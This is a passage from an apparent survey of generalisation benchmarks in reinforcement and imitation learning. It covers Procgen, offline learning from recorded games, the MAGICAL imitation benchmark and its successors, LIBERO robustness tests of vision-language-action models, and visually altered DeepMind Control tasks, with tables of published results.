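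The baseline and MSRL's entry both used PPO. MSRL added a penalty on large weights and carefully tuned its settings, including the size of the network. These changes raised the score with 200 levels from 0.200 to 0.529. If a new method beats an untuned PPO baseline by a similar margin, much of its advantage may come from tuning. TRI found that augmenting the images with random shifts helped consistently, while MSRL found no benefit from augmentation.

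Another team, Gamma, found that its trained agents could get stuck repeating a move that changed nothing when they always took their most probable action. When they sampled actions freely on new levels, they behaved too randomly and died early. Scores improved in every game when the agents favoured their most probable actions without always taking them. Getting stuck may also be why Keshari's heist agents did worse than random play when they always took their most probable action.

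The hidden games tested the learning algorithms, not whether a trained policy can play a game it has never seen, because every agent trained on the hidden game before its test. They also made up only a fifth of the final score. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) attempts the harder transfer to unseen games. It trains one model on twelve Procgen games and evaluates it on the other four, where the model can use earlier experience of the same level without changing its weights. The evaluation uses only one seed per game, so the result depends heavily on which level that seed produces.

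### Learning from recorded games

The agents described so far learned by playing. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested how well agents generalise when they learn only from recordings of other agents. They compared behavioural cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which also uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions led to good results, and with sequence models, which predict the next action from a series of earlier images and actions.

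For each game, they recorded a million steps of play by trained PPO agents on 200 levels. They used another 50 levels to choose settings and 100 more for testing. Cloning scored higher than the offline reinforcement-learning methods and the sequence models on both training and test levels. All of these methods scored lower than PPO agents that had learned by playing. The sequence models came close to cloning on the training levels but fell well behind it on new ones.

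In earlier work on fixed tasks, offline reinforcement learning had usually beaten cloning when the recordings included mediocre play. Mediratta and colleagues found the same when they trained and tested on a single Procgen level. When they used many levels, cloning won even if half the recordings came from an agent that scored only half as well as the expert. A ranking of methods on a fixed task can therefore change when the test uses new levels. Mediratta and colleagues think this is largely because offline reinforcement learning had trouble learning even its training levels.

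*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite on a set of tasks for teams of agents, where an offline reinforcement-learning method did best in every environment. The paper suggests the reason is that its recordings vary in quality, while cloning suits expert recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, since cloning also beat offline reinforcement learning on Mediratta and colleagues' mixed recordings. The two studies also used different tasks and algorithms, and either difference could be responsible.

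Mediratta and colleagues also varied the number of levels and the amount of data separately. With 200 levels, increasing the recordings from 1 million to 10 million steps raised the scores slightly and left the generalisation gap almost unchanged. With the recordings fixed at a million steps, raising the number of levels from 200 to 100,000 clearly improved the scores on new levels. In CoinRun, however, a million steps can cover at most about 20,000 of those levels, because a good agent needs at least 50 steps to finish one. The researchers also trained new PPO agents to make each set of recordings, so the demonstrators changed along with the levels.

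*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents inside a learned simulation of the games and reports higher returns than offline reinforcement learning on held-out levels of seven games. In its comparison, cloning averages only 5.31 on CoinRun, 4.03 on Maze and 2.1 on Heist. A policy with blanked-out images scores 5 on CoinRun, 4 or 5 on Maze and 2 or 3.5 on Heist, depending on the difficulty. The cloned policies therefore got little benefit from their images in these games, so beating them is weak evidence that a method generalises well.

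### One seed, many changes

A new seed changes so much at once that a drop from 0.9 on the training levels to 0.6 on new ones can't be traced to a single cause. The agent may have failed to recognise an enemy with a new picture, or it may have recognised everything and taken a wrong turn in an unfamiliar maze.

Researchers disagree on how to describe the difference between two levels. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* says the seed randomises the background and colours but leaves the dynamics the same. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) says only colours and layouts vary, and for that reason ranks Procgen as the easiest benchmark it uses. Mediratta and colleagues treat each level as having its own starting state and dynamics. The games support each description to some extent. In Maze, a seed mostly sets the walls and artwork, while in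 BossFight it also sets how much damage the enemy can take, which is closer to a change in the rules.

Ko and Ok (2022), in *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modified Procgen to separate two of the factors. They trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels with a single background, then tested them on the training levels with new backgrounds and, separately, on new levels. The table gives the average returns over five runs.

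| Game | Training levels | Training levels with new backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 5.63 | 0.87 | 4.83 |
| Heist | 9.20 | 5.18 | 4.13 |

In Chaser, the agents coped with new levels, but when the background changed their return fell to 0.87, close to the 0.5 that a policy scores without seeing the game. In Heist, both changes reduced returns severely. The average was slightly lower on new levels than on new backgrounds, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. A standard Procgen test gives one number for each game, so it would not separate the effect of new levels from that of new backgrounds. The agents are probably more sensitive to backgrounds here than in the standard version, where the training levels have a range of backgrounds and agents have some chance to learn that they don't matter.

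The effect of augmentation also depended on which factor changed. Ko and Ok set plain PPO's score to 1 in each game and averaged over several games. Randomly altering the images' colours and textures in a short phase after the main training raised the score on new backgrounds to 2.11 but lowered it to 0.87 on new levels. Randomly cropping the images throughout training had the opposite effect, with scores of 1.80 on new levels and 0.94 on new backgrounds. The two averages cover different sets of games, but within each set the augmentation helped with one change and hurt slightly with the other. A new seed changes both levels and backgrounds, so the benefit and the harm can partly cancel out.

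The mixture also causes trouble for research on representations. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes a way to make different parts of a representation track different factors, such as an object's colour and its position. Measuring success directly requires varying one factor while holding the others fixed, which Procgen's generator doesn't allow. The paper reports that returns recover better as training continues on unseen levels of CoinRun and Jumper, but it has no disentanglement scores for Procgen to show directly whether the representation changed as intended.

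### Versions with more control

Procgen's test levels also use the same pool of backgrounds, characters and layout rules as its training levels. A high test score is therefore only weak evidence that an agent could handle an enemy with artwork from outside that pool, or a maze larger than the generator can make.

C-Procgen has 200 or more settings, which let a researcher go beyond the original distribution. In Leaper, for example, one could train an agent on levels with few lanes and test it on levels with many, without changing the cars' speed. Tan and colleagues also added a function that returns each episode's settings when the generator has picked them at random, so a researcher can check whether failures cluster in, say, the levels with the most lanes. The extra control slows the simulation by only about 10%. The paper describes settings for rules, rewards, the agent's abilities and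 the structure of the map, but not for the choice of artwork.

A second extension, the US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* (short for "out of distribution"), can withhold some of the pictures for the agent, the enemies or the background during training and use them in the test. In platform games it can also withhold some of the difficulty settings that shape the level, either from the top of the range, which makes the agent extrapolate, or from the middle. Fourteen of the sixteen games support at least one of these options. Chaser, where Ko and Ok found that the background had such a large effect, is one of the two that support none.

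The test levels still need to be chosen carefully. In an example from the US Army Research Lab, the agent trains on CoinRun with half of the backgrounds withheld and is tested on all of them. If the generator picks backgrounds evenly, about half of the test levels will have a background the agent saw in training. An agent that completed 90% of the levels with familiar backgrounds and 50% of those with new ones would average 70%, so its performance would appear to drop by 20 percentage points on new backgrounds instead of 40. Reporting the two groups separately would avoid this. The benchmark's documentation lists its paper as in progress and gives no results.

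## Demonstrations in one setting, tests in others: MAGICAL

A Procgen agent practises on hundreds of levels, with a reward that shows when it is doing well. A robot that learns by imitation often has much less information, because its owner may record only a few demonstrations in one room and then expect it to do the same job in others. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020) introduces a set of tasks to test this kind of generalisation. The demonstrations for each task all come from one setting, and the tests take place in several others.

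### Why imitation needs its own test

An agent that learns by imitation receives no reward, so it has to infer the goal from what the demonstrator did. Suppose every demonstration shows a robot pushing a red square from the bottom right corner of a room to the top left. The goal could be to get the square to the top left, to get it to whichever corner is opposite its starting point, or to move red objects out of the way. All of these fit the demonstrations equally well, and so does repeating the same motor commands. They lead to different behaviour only when something changes, such as the square's colour or starting position. More demonstrations from the same starting point would not show which goal is right.

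Toyer and colleagues call this problem robust imitation learning. From a few demonstrations in one environment, an algorithm should infer what the demonstrator intended and do it in very different environments. Their example is a household robot that has to work out that its owner keeps a purple cravat out of the white wash on purpose, without seeing this happen thirty times.

Researchers had usually tested imitation in the same environment that supplied the demonstrations, often on tasks borrowed from reinforcement learning. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) shows that a method can do well on such tests without representing the goal. In MountainCar, a weak car must build up momentum to climb a hill. Gavenski and Rodrigues replayed one expert's recorded actions in 100 new episodes and got an average return of −104.87, better than the −110 that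 counts as solving the task. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they looked up the most similar state in the expert's recordings and copied the action taken there. This averaged 3,530, against 3,536 for the expert.

A few earlier papers had made their own altered tests. One trained an agent on demonstrations from a four-legged simulated creature, then tested it with two of the legs disabled. But the goal in such tasks was usually just to run forward, so there were few ways for an agent to learn the wrong goal.

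### The formal setup

A MAGICAL task has three parts:

T = (S, v_D, V)

S is a scoring function, v_D is the demonstration variant, and V is the set of test variants. S gives a complete episode a score from 0 to 1, where a perfect demonstrator scores 1 and a policy that does nothing scores 0. In all eight tasks, the score depends on where things are at the end of the episode. Researchers use the score only for evaluation, and the agent never sees it.

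Each variant specifies a distribution over starting states, a distribution over physical settings such as friction, and an episode length. The agent can't observe the physical settings directly. Every variant of a task has the same episode length, because ending an episode as soon as the robot succeeded would reveal something about the goal.

In MAGICAL, every demonstration of a task begins from the same state, with the same colours and arrangement of objects, whereas a Procgen agent trains on many contexts. Toyer and colleagues note that one can treat the demonstration variant as a single sample from an imaginary distribution over all the variants. Information about what else might vary must come from another source, such as augmentation or demonstrations of other tasks.

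### The eight tasks

All the tasks take place in a flat, square workspace. The robot has a gripper and can push blocks, which come in four shapes and four colours. Some tasks also have goal regions, which are coloured rectangles on the floor. The robot has 18 actions, each a combination of driving, turning and opening or closing the gripper, so a person can demonstrate a task with a keyboard. It acts eight times a second and sees the four most recent images, each 96 by 96 pixels.

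| Task | What the robot must do | Steps | Does colour matter? | Does shape matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | Push a block to the opposite corner | 80 | No | No |
| MoveToRegion | Drive into the goal region and stay there | 40 | No | No blocks |
| MatchRegions | Push all blocks of the region's colour, and no others, into the region | 120 | Yes | No |
| MakeLine | Arrange all the blocks in a line | 180 | No | No |
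| FindDupe | Find a copy of the block in the region and push it in too | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| FixColour | Push out the one block that doesn't match its region | 60 | Yes | No |
| ClusterColour | Sort the blocks into groups by colour | 320 | Yes | No |
| ClusterShape | Sort the blocks into groups by shape | 320 | No | Yes |

The test variants change the demonstration variant in seven ways.

| Variant | What changes |
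|---|---|
| Jitter | The robot and all objects shift and turn by up to 5% of the possible range |
| Layout | The robot, blocks and goal regions appear in random places, and the regions also change size |
| Colour | Blocks and regions get new colours |
| Shape | Blocks get new shapes |
| CountPlus | The number of blocks changes, along with their positions, colours and shapes |
| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength change slightly |
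| All | Every change that applies to the task happens at once |

Some combinations of task and variant make no sense. MoveToRegion has no blocks, so it has no Shape or CountPlus variant. MoveToCorner has no Layout variant because, if the block could start anywhere, the demonstrations would not show whether it belongs in the top left corner or on the opposite side of the workspace.

### Responsiveness and invariance

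The Colour variant tests different abilities in different tasks. Suppose that a MatchRegions episode has a blue region, three blue blocks and two red ones. If the blocks swap colours, the robot has to push different blocks, so the variant tests whether the policy responds to colour. The score is

S = (target blocks in the region / all target blocks) × (1 − other blocks in the region / all blocks in the region)

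where the target blocks are the ones that match the region. If the robot pushes in two blue blocks and one red one, it scores 2/3 × (1 − 1/3), or about 0.44. If it ignores colour and pushes in all five, it scores 1 × (1 − 2/5) = 0.6. A middling score therefore doesn't show that the policy uses colour at all.

In MoveToCorner, the same variant tests invariance. A yellow block has to go to the same corner as a red one, so the policy should behave the same way. The workspace is two units wide, and the robot gets full marks if the block ends within about 0.71 units of the corner. Beyond that, the score falls steadily to zero at about 1.41 units.

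The Colour variant is an appearance shift in MoveToCorner, where the right actions stay the same, but in MatchRegions it changes which actions earn a score. An encoder that discards colour would work well for MoveToCorner and be useless for MatchRegions. If a benchmark contained only tasks like MoveToCorner, a policy could do well without using any information about the objects.

### Behavioural cloning and GAIL

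Toyer and colleagues tested two main methods, behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which comes from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). GAIL trains two networks, a policy and a discriminator, against each other. The discriminator receives an image and an action and estimates D, the probability that they came from the policy instead of the demonstrator. The policy acts in the environment and receives a reward of −log D for each action. If D is 0.9, the reward is 0.11. If the discriminator can't distinguish the policy from the demonstrator, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. Both networks keep training, so the policy has to imitate the demonstrator more and more closely.

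In MAGICAL, GAIL policies trained by acting in the environment for a million steps, all in the demonstration variant. This practice should make them better than cloned policies at recovering from their own mistakes. But GAIL's objective is to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and takes each action in that variant, so it doesn't specify what a policy should do in other variants.

Toyer and colleagues recorded 25 demonstrations of each task, using several strategies to vary the movements. They trained each method five times on each task. Each run used a different random seed and ten of the 25 demonstrations, picked at random. They then tested every policy for 100 episodes on each variant. The table gives the average scores across tasks.

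| Method | Demonstration variant | Jitter | Shape | Colour | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

GAIL lost very little when the objects moved slightly, and cloning lost somewhat more. Both methods did badly when the objects moved to completely new places. In FixColour, for example, the robot often drove along a similar forward arc wherever it started. In MatchRegions, cloning's score fell from 0.77 on the demonstration variant to 0.07 on the Layout variant, and GAIL's fell from 0.94 to 0.21. Chen and colleagues later compared seven ways of training a cloned policy on this task, and all scored 0.04 or 0.05 on Layout.

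The Colour scores are easier to interpret one task at a time.

| Task | Does colour matter? | Cloning, demonstration variant | Cloning, Colour | GAIL, demonstration variant | GAIL, Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoveToCorner | No | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| MoveToRegion | No | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| MatchRegions | Yes | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| FindDupe | Yes | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
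| FixColour | Yes | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

A new block colour barely changed cloning's score in MoveToCorner but cut it by almost half in MatchRegions. GAIL's average score also fell further in the four tasks where colour matters, from 0.76 on the demonstration variant to 0.20 on Colour. In the other four, it still fell by about half, from 0.69 to 0.35.

GAIL's failure in MatchRegions has at least two possible explanations. It scored 0.92 on Jitter and 0.93 on Shape, so it could cope with small movements and new shapes. It may have learned where to collect blocks from without learning the rule about matching colours, or the new colours may have disrupted its perception. The second explanation is plausible because in MoveToRegion, where only the region's colour changes, GAIL's score fell from 1.00 to 0.40. Toyer and colleagues also saw robots freeze or drive the wrong way when an object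 had an unfamiliar colour. A score alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but a record of which blocks the robot pushed would help.

The Shape variant shows a similar contrast in the two sorting tasks. In ClusterColour, where shape doesn't matter, cloning scored 0.16 with the original shapes and 0.17 with new ones. In ClusterShape, where the blocks must be sorted by shape, new shapes reduced its score from 0.35 to 0.01.

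### Augmentation, camera view and multi-task training

By default, Toyer and colleagues augmented each image by shifting it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees, adding noise and changing the colours slightly. They then removed some or all of these alterations to see which helped. The table shows the results for behavioural cloning.

| Augmentation | Demonstration variant | Jitter | Shape | Colour | Layout |
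|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Noise and colour only | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| None | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from shifting and rotating the images. This helped most on Jitter, which involves similar small movements, and had almost no effect on Layout. It also improved the Colour score, which is hard to explain. Toyer and colleagues speculate that shifting and rotating the images encouraged the network to detect edges and corners without relying on a single colour channel.

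Changing the colours during training did surprisingly little for the Colour variant, but it rotated the hues by at most 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees), which is too little to turn a red block blue. A much larger rotation would still have left the right action unchanged in all eight tasks, because it applies to the whole image and matching blocks would still match. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what stronger colour augmentation could do.

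The camera view had a larger effect. By default, the image is egocentric, so the robot always appears in the same place, facing the same way, and the world moves around it. Toyer and colleagues compared this with an allocentric view, in which the camera stays still and shows the whole workspace. On Layout, the allocentric view reduced cloning's score from 0.14 to 0.04 and GAIL's from 0.22 to 0.03. On Colour, it raised GAIL's score from 0.27 to 0.39.

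GAIL's results in MoveToRegion show both effects clearly.

| View | Demonstration variant | Colour | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Allocentric | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

With the egocentric view, policies tended to turn until the region was straight ahead and then drive forward, which works wherever the region is. With the allocentric view, they often spun around or got stuck in a corner when the region moved. They may have relied on the region's usual position and made little use of the region itself. If so, their score of 0.95 on Colour is a poor sign of visual understanding, because a policy that ignores an object is unaffected by its colour. The Layout score reveals this problem. With the egocentric view, however, the robot often can't see the whole workspace. The project's code repository, *Multitask Assessment of Generalisation in Imitative Control Algorithms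 (MAGICAL)* (Toyer, Shah and colleagues, 2020), offers a compromise that combines three egocentric images with one of the whole workspace.

Multi-task training was a third attempt to supply the missing information. A single network learned all eight tasks, with a separate final layer for each, so its training data covered a wider range of colours and arrangements. For cloning, the average score stayed at 0.14 on Layout and fell from 0.39 to 0.30 on Colour. In MoveToCorner, the Colour score fell from 0.96 to 0.73. Toyer and colleagues suggest that the network may have used colour to identify the task. If a red block always indicated MoveToCorner in training, a block of another colour could trigger behaviour from a different task.

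GAIL did much worse with multi-task training, scoring 0.37 on the demonstration variant. This may be partly because it trained less on each task, since each task supplied an eighth of every training batch and the settings were otherwise the same as for a single task. Experience of other tasks could still help if the network had more time to learn them.

### What the averages hide

The average scores combine tasks of very different difficulty. On the demonstration variant, cloning scored 0.98 in MoveToCorner and 0.16 in ClusterColour. Its average was 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.29 that comes mostly from these differences between tasks. Scores usually varied much less across the five training runs within one task.

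Toyer and colleagues intended every demonstration variant to be solvable with existing methods, so that the difficulty would lie in generalising, but neither method reached 0.5 on the demonstration variants of MakeLine or either sorting task. As in some Procgen games, a low test score on these tasks may only mean that the policy never learned the task. MatchRegions, FindDupe and FixColour give clearer evidence, at least for GAIL, which scored 0.94 or more on their demonstration variants and no more than 0.32 on Layout.

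The averages also cover different tasks, because MoveToCorner has a demonstration variant but no Layout variant. On the seven tasks that have both, GAIL's average fell from 0.69 on the demonstration variant to 0.22 on the Layout variant. Much of the remaining score came from MoveToRegion, and the Layout average for the other six tasks was only 0.14.

Equal scores can also mean different things. In FixColour, an episode scores either 0 or 1, so an average of 0.5 means that the robot succeeds half the time. In MakeLine, a robot that leaves one block out of line in every episode also averages 0.5. Random layouts can raise scores by chance. Apprenticeship learning, an older method that Toyer and colleagues tried, scored 0 on MakeLine's demonstration variant but 0.04 on Layout, presumably because the blocks sometimes start almost in a line. Testing every variant with a policy that does nothing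 would show how many points come from this kind of luck.

Another weakness of CountPlus is that it changes the number of blocks together with their positions, colours and shapes. Since policies already fail when only the positions change, a low CountPlus score is almost no evidence of whether they can handle more blocks.

In NeurIPS's published reviews of *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* (2020), one reviewer objected that behavioural cloning and GAIL assume that the test environment matches the one in the demonstrations, so they naturally fail when it doesn't. Toyer and colleagues also call the failures unsurprising. The results are more useful for showing which changes hurt performance and by how much. The same reviewer asked for evidence that the benchmark ranks algorithms sensibly. The published paper includes apprenticeship learning and a variation on GAIL, both of which did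 worse than ordinary GAIL. But neither method is designed for robustness, so it remains unclear how well MAGICAL would rank methods that are.

Another reviewer doubted that success with such artificial tasks would carry over to real housework. This doubt seems fair, since the scenes are flat, with plain colours and no shadows, and there are only eight tasks. But the simplicity makes the tests easier to interpret, because a researcher can change a block's colour without affecting anything else. MAGICAL is therefore more useful for detecting a failure to generalise than for predicting success at real housework.

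The test also depends on a judgement about what the demonstrations mean. Toyer and colleagues chose starting arrangements that they thought would let a person infer the goal, and they ruled out misreadings they considered obvious. But a policy that pushes the block to the wrong place on a test variant may have learned a different goal that the demonstrations also support. Toyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which 14-month-old infants copied actions with objects of a new colour or shape, so people do share some of the assumptions needed to infer the intended goal. Giving people the same demonstrations and scoring them on the same test variants would directly check whether they can infer it.

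### Later tests of imitation

Several later projects built on MAGICAL's simulated world. Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) used it in *XIRL* to make X-MAGICAL, which tests whether a robot can learn from videos of robots with different bodies. The only task is to sweep three pieces of debris into a zone, and the robot can have one of four bodies: a gripper or a short, medium or long stick. A long stick can sweep all the debris at once, while a gripper may have to move the pieces one by one, so copying another body's movements wouldn't work.

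Their method learns a reward from the videos. It trains an encoder to match moments in one video with moments at the same stage of the task in another. The reward then depends on how close the current image is, in the encoder's representation, to the average final image of the demonstrations:

r(s) = −(1/κ) ‖φ(s) − g‖²

Here φ(s) is the representation of the current image, g is the average representation of the final images, and κ is a scaling constant. Zakka and colleagues found that the reward also worked for a body that did not appear in the videos, but a robot with that body still had to learn the task by reinforcement learning with this reward. The result therefore shows that the learned reward generalises, whereas MAGICAL tests whether the policy itself generalises zero-shot.

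Later papers have continued this work. *Learn what matters* (2022) reports better results than XIRL for every pairing of bodies it tested, although it used state vectors instead of images. *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions* (2023) used videos of the three sticks to help train the gripper. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) considers cases where some demonstrations are poor. X-MAGICAL has only one task, in which the robot's body changes, so these studies don't address the failures on Colour and Layout.

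Labyrinth, from Gavenski and Rodrigues, generates small mazes for imitation learning. It guarantees that no maze appears in both the training and test sets, and it can calculate the best action in every position, so a researcher can see where a policy goes wrong. Gavenski and Rodrigues trained policies on the shortest routes through 100 mazes and tested the policies on 100 others. The table shows the percentage of mazes that behavioural cloning solved.

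| Training | Training mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1,000 passes through the data | 37 | 2 |
| Small network, 10,000 passes | 100 | 34 |
| Larger network (ResNet-18) | 100 | 53 |

The first result mostly reflects too little training, since the policy couldn't solve most of its own training mazes. The other two are more informative, because both policies solved every training maze but the one with the larger network did much better on new mazes. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that even this policy had not learned to navigate. That may be too harsh, since it solved 53 of 100 new mazes, but every maze in this experiment starts at the lower left and ends at the upper right, so a general tendency to move up and right would help.

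Researchers now run similar tests on vision-language-action models, large networks that control a robot arm from images and a written instruction. The instruction states the goal, so it should remove much of the ambiguity in a demonstration. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the instruction. They started from LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks whose tests differ from the training demonstrations only by tiny changes in the objects' positions. Leading models succeed in over 90% of LIBERO's test episodes.

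When Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with meaningless letters, a model still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket, as in training. When they removed the bottle, the arm grasped at the empty space. Moving the objects further than usual reduced the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero on one group of tasks, while the newer π0.5 still had a success rate of 38%. The models often seemed robust to reworded instructions and altered objects, but Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to memorised movements. As with MoveToRegion's allocentric policies, a model can appear invariant to something because it ignores it.

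*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests seven kinds of change separately, including changes to the lighting, the background, the arrangement of objects and the robot's starting position. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 93.3% of episodes with new backgrounds but only 31.9% with new starting positions. Separate scores are useful because a model with a lower overall score can still do better on one kind of change. In a comparison in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT beats MemoryVLA by 69.6% to 55.0% overall, but MemoryVLA does much better with new starting positions, succeeding in 50.2% of episodes.

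The best models have since improved a great deal. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its model, trained on the standard demonstrations, had a success rate of 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, compared with 98.2% on the original LIBERO tests. The model succeeded in 96.2% of episodes with new starting positions for the robot, but it still had trouble with new camera angles and large rearrangements of the objects.

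## Changed colours, backgrounds and cameras in control tasks

The best robot models still perform worse from new camera angles, even though a different view leaves the task unchanged. This failure is easier to isolate in simulated control tasks. Researchers train an agent on a task with its standard colours, floor and camera, then test it on the same task rendered differently, so any lost return comes from how the policy uses its images.

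### Three ways to redraw a task

DMC Remastered, the recoloured version of the DeepMind Control Suite by Grigsby and Qi, covers 24 tasks. The program uses a number called the visual seed to pick a colour for the robot's body, a landscape photograph for the background, and a floor texture from hundreds of patterns such as rock, grass and ice. It also moves the camera and lights slightly. A researcher can render the same sequence of states in millions of ways, or switch on one kind of change at a time.

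*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced a second benchmark, DMControl-GB, with four sets of tests. Two randomise the colours of the robot, floor and background, one mildly and one strongly. The other two play natural videos behind the robot, replacing only the sky in the easy test and everything except the robot, including the floor, in the hard one.

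*The Distracting Control Suite* (2021) also changes how the DeepMind tasks look, with several levels of difficulty. By then, some methods could learn the original tasks as efficiently from images as from state vectors, but learning from images on real robots was still inefficient. The suite was an attempt to close this gap.

| Benchmark | What changes | What the agent sees in training |
|---|---|---|
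| DMC Remastered | Floor, background, body colour, camera, lighting | Standard appearance in the main tests |
| DMControl-GB | Colours or video backgrounds | Standard appearance only |
| Distracting Control Suite | Backgrounds, colours, camera | Can include the distractions |

The last column affects how to interpret a score. An agent trained with changing backgrounds can learn from experience that they don't affect the reward. If the agent sees only one appearance in training, as in the two-pixel example, this knowledge has to come from the network, the training method or the augmentation.

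### Results from 2020 and 2021

Grigsby and Qi trained agents on the standard images with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control, and tested them on 100 visual seeds. With random shifts as the only augmentation, their average return fell from 919 to 28 on walker-walk, where a two-legged body must walk, and from 713 to 20 on cheetah-run.

Most agents trained from scratch on a few of the altered appearances ended with scores similar to those of agents trained on the standard one, although some agents with augmentation collapsed early in training. This suggests that the new images were not much harder to learn from, and that the fall from 919 to 28 is mostly a failure of transfer.

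Grigsby and Qi then changed one kind of feature at a time and compared random shifts alone with shifts plus colour jitter. The table gives average returns for walker-walk and for ball-in-cup, in which a moving cup must catch a ball on a string.

| What changes in the test | Walker, shifts | Walker, shifts and jitter | Ball-in-cup, shifts | Ball-in-cup, shifts and jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 919 | 925 | 935 | 956 |
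| Lighting | 830 | 905 | 919 | 955 |
| Camera | 518 | 460 | 873 | 890 |
| Body colour | 551 | 853 | 261 | 928 |
| Floor | 31 | 535 | 147 | 949 |
| Background | 106 | 240 | 119 | 509 |
| Everything | 28 | 72 | 103 | 322 |

New lighting did little harm, but a new floor alone ruined the walker's performance. In ball-in-cup, colour jitter almost eliminated the harm from new floors, even though the test floors had new textures as well as new colours. Jitter did not help the walker when the camera moved. Even with jitter, the walker scored only 72 when everything changed at once, far below its score for any single change. A later benchmark, KAGE-Bench, separates visual factors more strictly.

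Grigsby and Qi also drew a single ball-in-cup state with hundreds of different floors and measured how much the encoder's representation varied. It varied much less in agents that had trained with random convolution, an augmentation that passes each image through a layer of random weights. This changes the colours and textures but mostly preserves the shapes. The same agents scored 933 on new floors, which fits the idea that a steadier representation helped the policy.

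Hansen and Wang used random convolution too, along with a new augmentation called random overlay. Overlay blends the training image equally with a photograph from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes:

o′ = 0.5o + 0.5ε

where o is the original image and ε is the photograph. Strong augmentation like this can destabilise reinforcement learning, so their method, SODA, keeps it away from the policy's own training. The policy learns from images with no alteration except random cropping. In alternate updates, the encoder receives an altered image, and a small extra network tries to predict the representation of the original from it. The loss is

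L = ‖ẑ/‖ẑ‖ − z\*/‖z\*‖‖²

where ẑ is the prediction and z\* is the target, which comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Both vectors have length 1 after the division, so the loss equals 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It reaches zero when they point the same way, which encourages the encoder to discard whatever the photograph added.

The next table compares SODA using overlay to an SAC agent that used only random cropping. In cartpole-swingup, a cart must swing a pole upright.

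| Test | Walker-walk, cropping | Walker-walk, SODA | Cartpole-swingup, cropping | Cartpole-swingup, SODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild colour changes | 636 | 811 | 763 | 859 |
| Strong colour changes | 400 | 692 | 590 | 805 |
| Video in the sky | 606 | 768 | 373 | 758 |
| Video everywhere | 56 | 381 | 110 | 429 |

SODA helped in every case but still lost much of its return when a video replaced the floor. Hansen and Wang noticed that their comparison agents tended to rely on shadows, which can correlate with reward in training but be absent in the test. Song and colleagues had described relying on such misleading cues as observational overfitting.

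SVEA (2021) trains the critic, the part of an SAC agent that estimates how much reward an action will bring, on original and strongly augmented images together. This makes learning more stable than using augmented images alone. Later methods were often compared with SVEA.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach with a method called SCPL. SCPL finds the pixels that most affect the critic's estimate, hides the rest, and trains the critic to give the same estimate from what remains. It also trains the policy to choose similar actions for original and altered images. The table gives average returns over five DMControl-GB tasks. SGQN, a 2022 method, also directs the critic towards important pixels.

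| Method | Strong colour changes | Video in the sky | Video everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 411 | 300 | 145 |
| SVEA | 895 | 848 | 467 |
| SGQN | 870 | 906 | 747 |
| SCPL | 930 | 930 | 853 |

The two easier tests now barely distinguish good methods, since SVEA and SCPL are only 35 points apart on colours. Methods have improved a lot on the hard video test since 2021.

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) test a broader set of changes: the robot's colour, the background colour, the background video, the camera's position, and the light's position, colour and movement. Each change has an easy and a hard version. In the camera test, for example, the point the camera looks at shifts by up to 0.08 units in each direction in the easy version and up to 0.15 in the hard one.

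VIGOR builds on TD-MPC2, which learns a model of how each action will change the image's representation and plans by trying out actions in that model. A new background can be especially damaging here because each prediction starts from the one before, so an error in the first representation carries through the whole plan. To reduce this problem, VIGOR adds photo overlays to half of each training batch and trains the model to predict, at every step of the plan, the representation of the image without the overlay.

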